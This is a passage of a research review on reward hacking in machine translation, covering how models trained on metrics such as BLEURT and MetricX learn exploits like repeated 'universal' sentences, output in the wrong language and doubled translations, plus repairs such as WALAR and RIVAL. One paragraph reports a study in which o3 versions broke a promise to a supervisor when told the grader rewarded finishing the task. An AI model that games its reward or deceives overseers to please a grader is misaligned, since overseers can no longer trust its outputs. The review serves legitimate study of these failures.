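Training on BLEURT failed badly from English into German and Chinese. From English into Finnish, it lowered BLEU by 51% but COMET by only 8%. In all three directions into English, it was stable and slightly raised COMET scores. This fits the earlier experiment in which Shu and colleagues trained on BLEURT only for translation into English and saw no collapse. Training on BARTScore led to a collapse in five of the six directions and a milder decline from Finnish into English. Training on COMET or UniTE never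 led to a collapse, but it lowered BLEU in every direction.

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the translation data, where many similar reviews made such sentences easy for the model to produce. BLEURT's high scores then made them more frequent. BLEURT's training data may also have contributed, since it came partly from the same kind of texts. They blame BARTScore's design, because a metric that relies on a language model's probabilities can favour text that is merely easy to generate. When they used a one-directional version of BARTScore, training produced suffixes that could follow a correct translation without lowering its score. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not test them by changing the data.

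Continuing to train on reference translations alongside the metric helped. When the metric's loss had 40% or 60% of the weight, scores on the learned metrics improved and scores on the word-based ones stayed stable. Training on two metrics together also helped. Combining BLEURT with COMET raised the COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%, and combining BLEURT with BERTScore also worked well.

The output's entropy, which measures how evenly it is spread over different sentences, confirms that the repeated sentences disappeared. After training on BLEURT alone, the entropy was 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally frequent sentences. With either combination, it was 11.55 bits, the same as for the references and the maximum for 3,003 sentences.

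Combining metrics works only if they have different weaknesses. Yan and colleagues had no human ratings and detected each failure because other metrics disagreed with the one used in training. They acknowledge that this method cannot reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

Lo, Larkin and Knowles (2023), in *Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC23)*, describe a related problem they call universal scores. They tested metrics on deliberately weak translations, many from early stages of a model's training. For English to German, one metric, Calibri-COMET22, gave exactly the same score to 210 segments and another score to 206, although other metrics scored those segments very differently. GEMBA-MQM gave almost all the weak translations its lowest possible score. GRPO would learn little from scores with so many ties.

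### How far a model can move before quality falls

The translation experiments show that quality can fall, but they do not provide a rule for when. In 2022, Gao and colleagues looked for one using general-purpose language models from the GPT-3 series. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences. They optimised a small model's score and used the large model to track the "true" reward throughout.

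They express the distance from the starting model as d = √KL, using the same Kullback-Leibler divergence as the penalty in GRPO. The true reward, measured from a starting value of 0, followed one formula when they picked the best of n samples and another when they used reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for the best of n,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. For the best of n samples, KL equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward would be 0.80 for the best of 8 and would peak at 1.00 for the best of about 148. For the best of 60,000, it would fall to 0.66, although the small model's score would still be rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results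 for up to 60,000.

Better reward models delayed the decline. β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the model being trained against the reward mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

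Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n selection did to reach a similar result, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be too strict or too loose for another. They also found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved but did not raise the true reward at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

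They attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers tend to be better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and this rule fails once answers become very long. One remedy is to collect new ratings as the model changes and retrain the reward model. If α and β stay constant and the distances are additive, doing this in k equal stages raises the final true reward by β · d · log k. Retraining reduces the damage from unfamiliar outputs, but not the loss from ordinary random error.

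*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the result to DPO and similar methods. The reinforcement learning formula also described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias is not necessarily enough.

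None of these experiments used translation metrics, and their judges were models rather than people. The values of α and β for BLEURT and SEScore2 are unknown. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might fail for more capable models that deliberately manipulate the reward, though they did not expect the models they tested to do this. Still, several of the training curves of He and colleagues have the same general shape, a rise followed by a fall.

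### Likely weaknesses of SEScore2 as a reward

SEScore2 appears to be untested as a reward, so what follows is inference from its design. Its training data consisted of sentences with at most five edits, identical pairs and unrelated sentences. A translation model in training can produce many outputs that resemble none of these.

Suppose the reference is "We don't speak Italian."

| Output | Why SEScore2 may misjudge it | Likely score |
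|---|---|---|
| "None of us knows any Italian." | Its training data has almost no free rewordings | Too low |
| "We don't speak Italian. We don't speak Italian." | Doubling a text hardly changes its average embedding | Too high |
| "Wir sprechen kein Italienisch." | Its training data has no correct translations in the wrong language | Too high |

The first weakness would pull the model towards the reference's wording. ACES, by Amrhein and colleagues, includes cases that could expose it. One pairs a reference about the musicians who influenced an album with two translations. The correct translation reads "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though." The wrong one copies the reference but replaces Madonna with "Garza". SEScore2's training data contains many errors like "Garza", probably labelled −5, but hardly any correct sentences that differ from the reference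 as much as the correct translation does here. If SEScore2 scores that translation below −5, training will favour the one with the wrong name.

Changes in word order may cause the opposite problem. Another ACES example swaps Oslo and Zurich, which puts an event in each city in the wrong year. SEScore2's training data contains no deliberate swaps, and the metric averages the embeddings of all words, so a sentence with the same words in a different order may still score well.

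SEScore2 may reward output in the wrong language, which is a particular concern given what happened to NLLB. It starts from a multilingual language model, which tends to represent a sentence and its translation similarly, and Amrhein and colleagues suspect that such shared representations harm metrics. The unrelated sentences that serve as examples of complete failure in SEScore2's training data are also in the target language, so the metric is never trained to penalize the right meaning in the wrong language. If a weak model can only translate a difficult sentence badly, it might earn a higher reward by copying the source unchanged.

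Training favours an overrated output only if it scores higher than the alternatives. A doubled translation may score almost as well as a single one, but a near tie would not make training favour it. SEScore2's labelling rule probably treats a dropped "not" as a minor error. The omission would still lower the score slightly, so training would not encourage the mistake but would do little to correct it.

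SEScore2 may be better protected than BLEURT against universal translations, because it was trained to score unrelated sentences at −50. But those were ordinary sentences written by people, unlike the hotel review with its invented word, so the training may not protect against text of that kind. A developer could check for the other weaknesses before training by scoring a few hundred altered references. Universal translations are harder to rule out in advance, since Yan and colleagues found the ones for BLEURT only by training a translation model with BLEURT as the signal.

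## Exploits found in reinforcement learning and rewards built to block them

Two projects, WALAR and RIVAL, have recorded how translation models exploited rewards similar to SEScore2 and have tried to prevent it. How SEScore2 itself would fail as a reward has to be inferred. WALAR adds checks to a reference-free metric, while RIVAL retrains the reward model as the translation model changes.

### Outputs that MetricX overrated

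Yifeng Liu, Siqi Ouyang, Lei Li (who also worked on SEScore2) and colleagues present WALAR in *Mending the Holes*. WALAR aims to improve translation for languages with few translated texts, so it trains only on untranslated sentences and uses MetricX without a reference translation. When the metric's score was the entire reward, the models learned to produce several kinds of output that scored well but were not proper translations.

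The examples come from FLORES-101, a test set with the same sentences in 101 languages. Liu and colleagues write MetricX's penalty points as negative numbers, so 0 is a perfect score and −25 is the worst.

| Requested translation | Right language, added content | Wrong language | Paraphrase in the source language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | −3.11 | −1.85 (Portuguese) | – |
| English to Polish | −3.17 | −3.52 (Slovak) | – |
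| English to Chinese | −3.70 | −3.59 (Japanese) | −0.66 |
| French to German | −0.29 | −0.35 (Italian) | −0.37 |

The English sentence to be translated into Chinese describes how the company Ring began, when its founder could not hear his doorbell from his garage workshop. The highest-scoring output is a longer English retelling of the story, with no translation. The Chinese output wrongly gives the company's original main business as attracting customers with doorbells, but it loses fewer points than MQM subtracts for one major error.

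The sentence to be translated into Spanish says only that a doctor discovered a highly drug-resistant form of tuberculosis in a South African region. The Spanish output adds that the bacterium resists most conventional antibiotics and needs special drugs. The Portuguese output adds no information and scores 1.26 points higher, so if training compared these two outputs, it would favour the one in the wrong language. None of the examples includes the score of a correct translation, so they do not prove that each flawed output scores higher than a correct one.

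Another exploit works because MetricX processes all its input texts as one joined sequence, with or without a reference. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct learned to write its translation twice. The second copy appeared where a reference normally would, and the score was high because the two copies matched exactly. In an early experiment, the model did this in 100% of cases. The exploit did not appear in the larger models, Qwen3-8B and LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca. xCOMET joins its inputs in a similar way and may have the same weakness. SEScore2 processes the reference and the translation separately, so a repeated translation could not pass for a reference.

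The larger models failed mainly by writing in the wrong language. LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a translation model that covers 101 languages, did this in 7.67% of its outputs before training and in 92.43% after training on MetricX alone. MetricX cannot identify which language the user asked for.

### WALAR's repaired reward

WALAR adds two scores to the metric's. The first is a language check, which lowers the reward for output in the wrong language. The second comes from word alignment, a technique that links each word in the source to its counterpart in the translation. Added content leaves words in the translation without a link, and dropped content leaves words in the source without one. An F1 score covers both:

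F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the translation's words that have a link and R is the share of the source's words that have one. In simplified form, the reward for an output in the right language is

reward = metric score + α · F1,

where α sets the weight of the alignment.

For a ten-word source sentence, a translation that covers every word but adds ten invented ones has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A translation that covers only five of the words and adds nothing has the same F1, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. With α = 20, either translation would score 6.7 points lower than a fully aligned one. This is more than the penalty for a major error if the metric keeps its 25-point scale.

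Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca with and without the added checks to find out what each part contributes. The last two columns below cover translation out of seven languages into many others. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that counts matching word pieces, so it also works for languages written without spaces.

| Reward used in training | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
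|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| Metric only | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| Metric and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| Metric, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Reference translations | 0% | 62.0 | – | – |

xCOMET has trouble recognising the wrong language too, so the score of 0.01 probably means that the evaluation gave such outputs no credit. The drop to 40 tokens is also hard to interpret, because some languages need fewer tokens than others for the same content.

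The language check solved the language problem but did not stop the model from adding content. Translations were still 27% longer than the references, and spBLEU was lower than before training although xCOMET had risen by five points. Judged by xCOMET alone, the model would have looked successful. Word alignment brought the length to within about 5% of the references and raised spBLEU above its starting value, but lowered xCOMET by 0.6 points. Results for translation into the seven languages follow the same pattern.

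Liu and colleagues chose the weight of the alignment by testing six values on a separate set of sentences.

| α | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | 73.58 | −4.38 |
| 5 | 18.32 | 73.99 | −4.82 |
| 10 | 19.21 | 73.44 | −5.17 |
| 15 | 19.55 | 72.85 | −5.15 |
| 20 | 19.71 | 72.53 | −5.27 |
| 25 | 16.66 | 71.09 | −5.35 |

They chose 20, which has the highest spBLEU. They trusted spBLEU more than the learned metrics because it follows a fixed rule, which makes it more reliable for low-resource languages, and because training on a learned metric can inflate scores on such metrics. But the scores don't make 20 an obvious choice, since four-fifths of the gain in spBLEU came from going from 0 to 5, which also raised xCOMET slightly. Going from 5 to 20 raised spBLEU by another 1.4 points but lowered xCOMET by 1.5.

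Some of that decline may reflect a real loss of quality. Good translations often restructure a sentence or replace an idiom, which leaves words without an obvious counterpart. A heavy weight on alignment could push the model towards word-for-word translation, which would also tend to raise spBLEU. Alignment also requires text to be divided into words, so Liu and colleagues left out target languages written without spaces, except Chinese, which they split into words with a program.

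### What WALAR achieved

The full training set had 254,000 untranslated sentences, 250 for each of 1,016 language directions. On 1,414 directions of FLORES-101, LLaMAX's average spBLEU rose from 17.27 to 19.49 and its xCOMET score from 64.97 to 71.34. Qwen3-8B and the smallest TranslateGemma model also improved, but by less than one spBLEU point. The much smaller NLLB still had a higher spBLEU of 24.32 and about the same xCOMET score.

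Gemini 3 Flash, a language model that judged the translations using a reference, gave LLaMAX an average score of 57.25 out of 100 before training and 67.03 after. One of the improved sentences concerns ZMapp, an antibody treatment that did less to prevent deaths than its developers had hoped. Before training, LLaMAX's Chinese translation said that mortality was lower than expected, which made a disappointing result sound good. After training, LLaMAX wrote that ZMapp had failed to achieve the expected effect.

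Native speakers compared translations from LLaMAX before and after training, in random order.

| Direction | WALAR better | Equal | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

This is the best evidence that the reward improved the translations, not just their scores. Azerbaijani was not among the source languages in training, so some of the improvement carried over to new languages. But the raters compared WALAR only with the starting model, so it is still untested whether people would prefer α = 20 to α = 5 or notice the benefit of word alignment.

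*Translation with Thought* (2026), which trains models to reason before they translate difficult passages, describes a model that raised a COMET-type reward by producing vague paraphrases or copying words from the source. The remedy, simpler than word alignment, was to combine COMET with BLEU in the reward. Both scores then rose together in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. However, BLEU needs a reference translation for every training sentence, which word alignment does not.

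### A reward model that was right 99.5% of the time

WALAR's checks target flaws its developers had already seen. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that was harder to write a rule for. The researchers, mainly at the Chinese video platform Bilibili, wanted to translate informal video subtitles into English.

Instead of using an existing metric, they trained a reward model with 72 billion parameters on pairs of translations. GPT-4o wrote the "strong" translation in each pair and Qwen2.5-7B, the model they planned to improve, wrote the "weak" one. From the scores r_s and r_w of the two translations, the reward model's probability that the strong one is better is

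P = exp(r_s) / [exp(r_s) + exp(r_w)],

and training minimises −log P. For example, scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13.

The reward model picked the strong translation 99.5% of the time. Li and colleagues then used its scores to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The reward rose steadily and the translations were of normal length, but the resulting model was worse than one trained by ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4o's translations. Some outputs translated sentences that were not in the source. As judged by GPT-4o, the gap between the outputs and the strong translations narrowed and then widened during training, while the reward model's scores improved continuously.

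Li and colleagues attribute the 99.5% accuracy to the uniformity of the data. All the weak translations came from one model before training, so the reward model could do well by recognising that model's typical faults. Training then changed the model's outputs, and the accuracy figure did not cover the new ones. Invented sentences were not among the original faults, so the reward model had not learned to mark them down.

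### Retraining the reward model

RIVAL alternates between two steps, an idea that Li and colleagues took from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. In the first step, the current translation model translates the source texts, and the reward model learns to score these translations below the strong ones. In the second step, the translation model trains on the updated reward. The joint objective is

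min over r, max over π of E[r(x, y_π)] − E[r(x, y_strong)],

where r is the reward model, π the translation model, y_π its translation of source x and y_strong the strong translation. The reward model widens the gap between the two scores, and the translation model narrows it.

If the translation model starts to invent sentences, they appear among the weak translations in the next round, and the reward model can learn to penalize them without a developer having to identify the problem first. The reward model also trains on some outputs from earlier rounds so that it continues to penalize old faults. The program drops pairs of nearly identical translations because the reward model would learn little from them.

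On subtitles, GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and style.

| Model | GPT-4o's average score | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| RIVAL, original reward model | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, after one retraining | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, after two retrainings | 3.53 | 66.49 |

The method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning before one retraining and better after it. A second retraining lowered GPT-4o's score again, mostly for accuracy and coherence, although the CometKiwi score rose slightly. Li and colleagues suspect that preferences alone leave the model too much freedom, because many changes can make a text look more like the strong translation.

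Their remedy was to have the reward model also predict each translation's BLEU score against the strong translation. Its training loss became the sum of the preference loss and the average error of the BLEU prediction. The model needs the strong translation only to learn this, so it can later estimate BLEU for new outputs without a reference. The estimates were rough, with an average error of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested this version on WMT data, where these are the English-to-Chinese results:

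| Reward model | BLEU, preferences only | CometKiwi, preferences only | BLEU, with BLEU prediction | CometKiwi, with BLEU prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.34 | 69.64 | 34.76 | 69.12 |
| After one retraining | 31.74 | 70.83 | 38.62 | 69.72 |
| After two retrainings | 30.14 | 71.91 | 39.39 | 72.60 |

With preferences alone, BLEU fell in each round while CometKiwi rose. Both rose when BLEU prediction was added, and the final model was slightly ahead of ordinary fine-tuning (38.77 BLEU and 71.39 CometKiwi). Li and colleagues did not use BLEU prediction for subtitles, where the second retraining had done harm, so it is unknown whether it would have helped there.

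Training on Chinese and English also made the model worse at other languages. In English-to-German translation, BLEU fell from 27.23 to 25.25 and CometKiwi from 71.53 to 68.74. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered them further, to 22.16 and 67.88.

The subtitle results depend heavily on GPT-4o, which wrote the strong translations and then used them as references when judging the others. An output could therefore score higher by resembling GPT-4o's style. Li and colleagues had three people rate some of the subtitles, and the ratings were highly consistent with GPT-4o's scores, which makes a large distortion less likely.

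### What each repair assumes

A metric with a flaw cannot correct itself, so each repair has to bring in some other information about what a good translation is.

| Repair | Added information | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on length and language | A language detector and typical length ratios | Fluent errors of normal length |
| WALAR | A language detector and word alignment | Wrong words that still align, and good free translations |
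| BLEU in the reward | Reference translations | Correct wording that differs from the reference |
| Retraining in RIVAL | A better translator | Faults that the better translator shares |
| KL penalty | None | Any flaw within reach of the starting model |

Rules take little compute and reliably block the exploits they are written for. The penalty that He and colleagues apply for length and language would have caught the Portuguese and Japanese outputs above, and probably the English paraphrase. It would have been less likely to catch a translation that replaces one fact with another without changing the length.

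Retraining can respond to faults that nobody predicted, but only after they have become common enough to appear in the new training data. It also relies on the strong translator's output being better than the translation model's, which is true of fewer sentences as the model improves. A reward model that is still trained to prefer GPT-4o's translations will then penalize some translations that are better than GPT-4o's. Many low-resource languages have no strong translator, so WALAR's approach is more useful for them.

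The KL penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead proposes steering training towards solutions where small changes in the model hardly affect the reward, because the reward tends to be more accurate there.

A KL penalty is weakest against a flaw that is already common. Before training, LLaMAX wrote 7.67% of its translations in the wrong language. Raising that share to 92.43% could require a KL divergence of as little as about 2.1. With β = 0.1, the penalty could be as little as 0.2 points of reward, while the Portuguese sentence scored 1.26 points more than the Spanish one. A much larger β might have prevented the change, but RIVAL doesn't test this. Its formal objective limits the KL divergence, but Li and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their experiments.

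*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) identifies a case in which the KL penalty can fail completely. If a metric's errors have heavy tails, meaning that a few outputs have enormously inflated scores, a model can gain a lot of reward from those outputs while barely changing its behaviour. For example, if an output has a one-in-a-million probability and a score that is 10,000 points too high, raising its probability to 1% adds 100 points to the average reward but less than 0.1 to the KL divergence. A reward with fixed limits prevents this. MetricX can be wrong by at most 25 points, so the same change would add at most 0.25. SEScore2's scores also have limits, which protects it from this extreme case but not from ordinary exploits.

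In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a more general limit for a fixed automatic checker that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. The checker gives the same verdicts whether or not the accepted outputs contain errors, so the training record looks the same too. A monitoring program that uses only this record cannot detect the errors better than chance. No adjustment based on the record alone, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer errors without a loss of correct outputs.

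The proposed solution is to audit some of the accepted outputs for correctness and use the results to correct the direction of training. In an experiment with a language model, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell, and the audits reversed this. Translation metrics differ from such a checker because they give graded scores and often mark down good translations, so the proof does not apply to them directly. The practical advice still applies, since a bilingual reader who looked at a few dozen of the highest-scoring outputs each round would have noticed the Portuguese, the doubled translations and the invented subtitles, none of which showed in the reward.

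### Stumbling on a flaw and aiming at the grader

A translation model can learn these exploits without knowing that a metric is scoring it, because training makes any high-scoring output more frequent, including one that first appeared by accident. A model could also act on a belief about what its grader rewards, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. To measure it, they trained two copies of a language model on invented documents with opposite claims about what the grader and another party, such as the developer, prefer, and compared the copies' behaviour. They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. A late version broke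 the promise in 87% of cases if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leadership wanted honesty, and in 9% if they said the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across several tests of coding style, later versions also favoured the grader's preferred style more on average, though the evidence was mixed on some tests. Training models to exploit their reward increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the mostly coding-related tasks they tested, which did not include translation.

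## Judging a system that was tuned on a metric

Once a developer has used a metric to train a system or choose its output, that metric's score is no longer good evidence of the system's quality. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference. It also arises if the developer evaluates the system with a different metric that shares the first one's errors.

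Interference is direct if the metric is used to choose the output, as when a system generates several translations and keeps the best-scoring one. It is indirect if the metric was used earlier, to select the training data or to supply the reward that changed the model's weights. COMET-22 scores rose during RAFT while NLLB drifted into the wrong languages, probably because of indirect interference through a related metric. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more, and they tested one case of each.

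### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Their direct case was minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which picks the candidate translation most similar to the others. Each candidate is compared with all the others as if they were references, and the program keeps the one with the highest average score:

choice = the candidate hᵢ that maximises (1/n) · Σⱼ u(hᵢ, yⱼ),

where u is the metric and y₁ to yₙ are the translations that stand in for references. They are usually the candidates themselves.

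Suppose a model produces three translations of "Non parliamo italiano", and a metric compares them on SEScore2's scale. The scores are invented.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: We don't speak Italian. | – | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| B: We do not speak Italian. | −1 | – | −6 | −3.5 |
| C: We don't speak Spanish. | −5 | −6 | – | −5.5 |

The program picks A. It doesn't use the Italian sentence, so it picks the translation with the most support among the candidates, which may not be correct. If two of the three had named Spanish, it would have picked one of those.

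MBR decoding would let a developer use SEScore2 on text without human references, because the candidate translations serve as references for one another. The drawback is the amount of computation, since 256 candidates require about 65,000 comparisons per source sentence.

### What selection does to the scores

Pombal and colleagues had Tower-V2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, generate 20 candidates for each text in the WMT 2023 test sets. They compared MBR decoding with greedy decoding, in which the model produces one translation by always taking the most probable next token. These are the English-to-Chinese results:

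| Selection | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| By COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| By BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| By chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

COMET, BLEURT and chrF scores were each highest for the translations selected with that metric. Selecting by COMET also improved the CometKiwi and MetricX scores, but chrF and BLEU fell by about four points. BLEURT fell slightly in this language pair but agreed with COMET in the other three.

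The effect varied across translations, which the averages don't show. When Pombal and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter version, both using greedy decoding, COMET and chrF agreed on which translation was better in more than 70% of cases. When they compared translations selected with COMET to the same model's greedy translations, agreement fell to about 63%. In roughly a third of cases, COMET rose while chrF fell, which caused the averages to disagree. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost two points on average. Between systems that had not used COMET, a lead of that size would normally mean that people preferred the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time.

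Since chrF has its own faults, Pombal and colleagues also compared COMET with human scores from WMT 2024. COMET's scores were distorted in the same way for a Tower-V2 system that had used COMET for MBR decoding. Automatic metrics ranked that system first in every language pair, but human raters did not.

Metrics based on language models are affected too. In Chinese-to-English translation, selecting by InstructScore improved the InstructScore result from −6.07 to −4.86 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 81.00.

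### Filtering training data did less harm

For the indirect case, Pombal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They either drew the pairs at random or took those that a reference-free metric scored highest. The English-to-Chinese results were:

| Training data | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
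| Random | 76.78 | 67.79 | 70.19 | 3.78 | 24.36 |
| Best by CometKiwi | 79.28 | 72.99 | 74.35 | 2.86 | 26.57 |
| Best by xCOMET | 77.51 | 68.54 | 75.27 | 2.97 | 26.13 |
| Best by MetricX | 78.74 | 72.08 | 74.85 | 2.66 | 24.04 |

Nearly all scores improved with filtering, including most of the word-matching ones, so the improvement over random data is probably real. But each filter produced the best score on its own metric, which makes it hard to tell which filter is best.

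Indirect interference is not always this mild. A filter only chooses among existing translations, but reinforcement learning repeatedly scores the model's own outputs, which gives it many chances to exploit the metric's weaknesses. In the English-to-Chinese results of *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.2 BLEU without tuning and 35.8 when CometKiwi-22 picked the best of eight translations. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning with a larger CometKiwi as its only reward scored 27.8 BLEU, although its xCOMET score was higher than with best-of-eight selection (78.0 against 77.0).

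### Why a second metric is a weak check

A common precaution is to tune on one metric and report another. This works only if the two metrics make different errors. Suppose tuning raises the first metric by two points, of which one is real improvement and one is error. If the second metric's errors are equally large and correlate at 0.6 with the first's, its score should rise by about 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 points. That would look like confirmation of most of the gain, although only one point is real.

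Learned metrics are likely to share mistakes because most are trained on similar human ratings and have similar designs. In Pombal and colleagues' data, COMET and BLEURT scores for individual translations had a correlation of 0.75. Some of that correlation arises because both metrics score good translations highly. But selecting translations by BLEURT also distorted the relationship between COMET and chrF, though less than selecting by COMET did.

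WMT's organisers face this problem when they rank dozens of systems before the human ratings are ready. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) combined three trained metrics with scores from two prompted language models. They warned that the ranking might favour systems that select their output with metrics. They included the language models to reduce this bias, but some participants had used the same judging method as a reward.

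Two English-to-Czech systems show how far the two kinds of metric can diverge:

| System | CometKiwi-XL | xCOMET-XL | Score from GPT-4.1 | Score from Command A | Combined rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laniqo | 0.643 | 0.608 | 69.9 | 67.3 | 8.6 |
| Claude 4 | 0.606 | 0.522 | 83.0 | 78.6 | 8.8 |

The trained metrics favour Laniqo and the language models favour Claude 4 by a wide margin. Combining the scores makes the systems look almost equal and hides this disagreement, which is a reason to have people check the translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that WMT's official ranking relied on professional annotators instead.

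A second metric must also be able to tell good translations apart. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested this on about 200 paragraphs per language pair, each with eight translations from systems in the 2025 competition. The best trained metric had a Kendall correlation with human scores of 0.052 for English to Chinese and 0.086 for English to Russian, so it ordered roughly 53% and 54% of pairs of translations correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which compared the translations two at a time, reached 0.231 and 0.308. Wu and colleagues then used Gemini to choose the translations for their 2026 entry, so it could no longer be used as an independent check on that entry.

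A metric can do well in a test because of the translations used in it. According to *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025), if those translations differ more in how well they preserve meaning than in fluency, the test favours metrics that emphasise meaning. A developer who tunes a system on the top-ranked metric and checks it with the second-ranked one may therefore miss a loss of fluency.

BLEU and chrF err in different ways from learned metrics, so a drop in either is a useful warning but not proof of harm. Tan and colleagues found that smaller models never overtook larger ones on BLEU or chrF++, even when CometKiwi-22 was used to select from up to 1,024 candidates. But for English to Japanese, human raters gave the 7-billion-parameter model with this selection 67.4 out of 100, compared with 60.2 for a model twice its size without selection.

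### Correcting the score with other metrics

Pombal and colleagues also developed MintAdjust, a method for correcting inflated scores. It learns how COMET's scores normally relate to those of chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, using translations that no metric selected. For a tuned system, it replaces the actual COMET score with one predicted from the other four metrics. If ordinary translations with a certain combination of scores usually get 87 on COMET, a tuned translation with that combination also gets 87, even if its actual COMET score was 90. MintAdjust makes its predictions with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and needs no human ratings.

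The test covered 11 language pairs from WMT 2024 and used comparisons between the COMET-tuned Tower-V2 and other systems. The figures are soft pairwise accuracy, the system-level measure that WMT also used in 2025. The last column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Method | All systems | Strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
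| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

The correction made practically no difference across all systems and helped only slightly among strong ones. Even though COMET had selected Tower-V2's translations, uncorrected COMET was at least as accurate as the other learned metrics, so replacing it with one of them would not have improved the ranking. Switching to chrF, which is less closely related to COMET, would not have helped either, because chrF was much less accurate.

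The choice of input metrics mattered more than the correction method. With only reference-based metrics as input, MintAdjust reached 0.8512 across all systems, while simply averaging the same metrics' rescaled scores for each translation reached 0.8457. Pombal and colleagues compared these combinations on the test data itself, so the best results may be partly luck. Interference also distorts the scores MintAdjust uses as input, so the method relies on those distortions being smaller than COMET's and partly cancelling out.

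### Selecting with several metrics

Another approach is to make the selection less dependent on one metric. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested several ways of choosing among 128 candidate translations generated by Gemini 1.0 Pro for each source text. Learned metrics overestimated the quality of the selected translations relative to human ratings, even when a different learned metric was used to select them.

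To remedy this, they combined the candidates' ranks on several metrics. Suppose one candidate ranks 1st, 40th and 50th on three metrics and another ranks 5th, 6th and 4th. The second is chosen because its average rank is 5, while the first's is about 30. A translation that exploits a flaw in only one metric is therefore unlikely to be chosen. In the human evaluation, selecting with a combination of metrics produced better translations than selecting with a single metric.

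This is stronger evidence than MintAdjust's small gain, because people judged the quality of the translations. But combining metrics makes evaluation harder, because every metric in the combination has influenced the output, which leaves fewer independent metrics to check it.

### Removing noise from the comparisons

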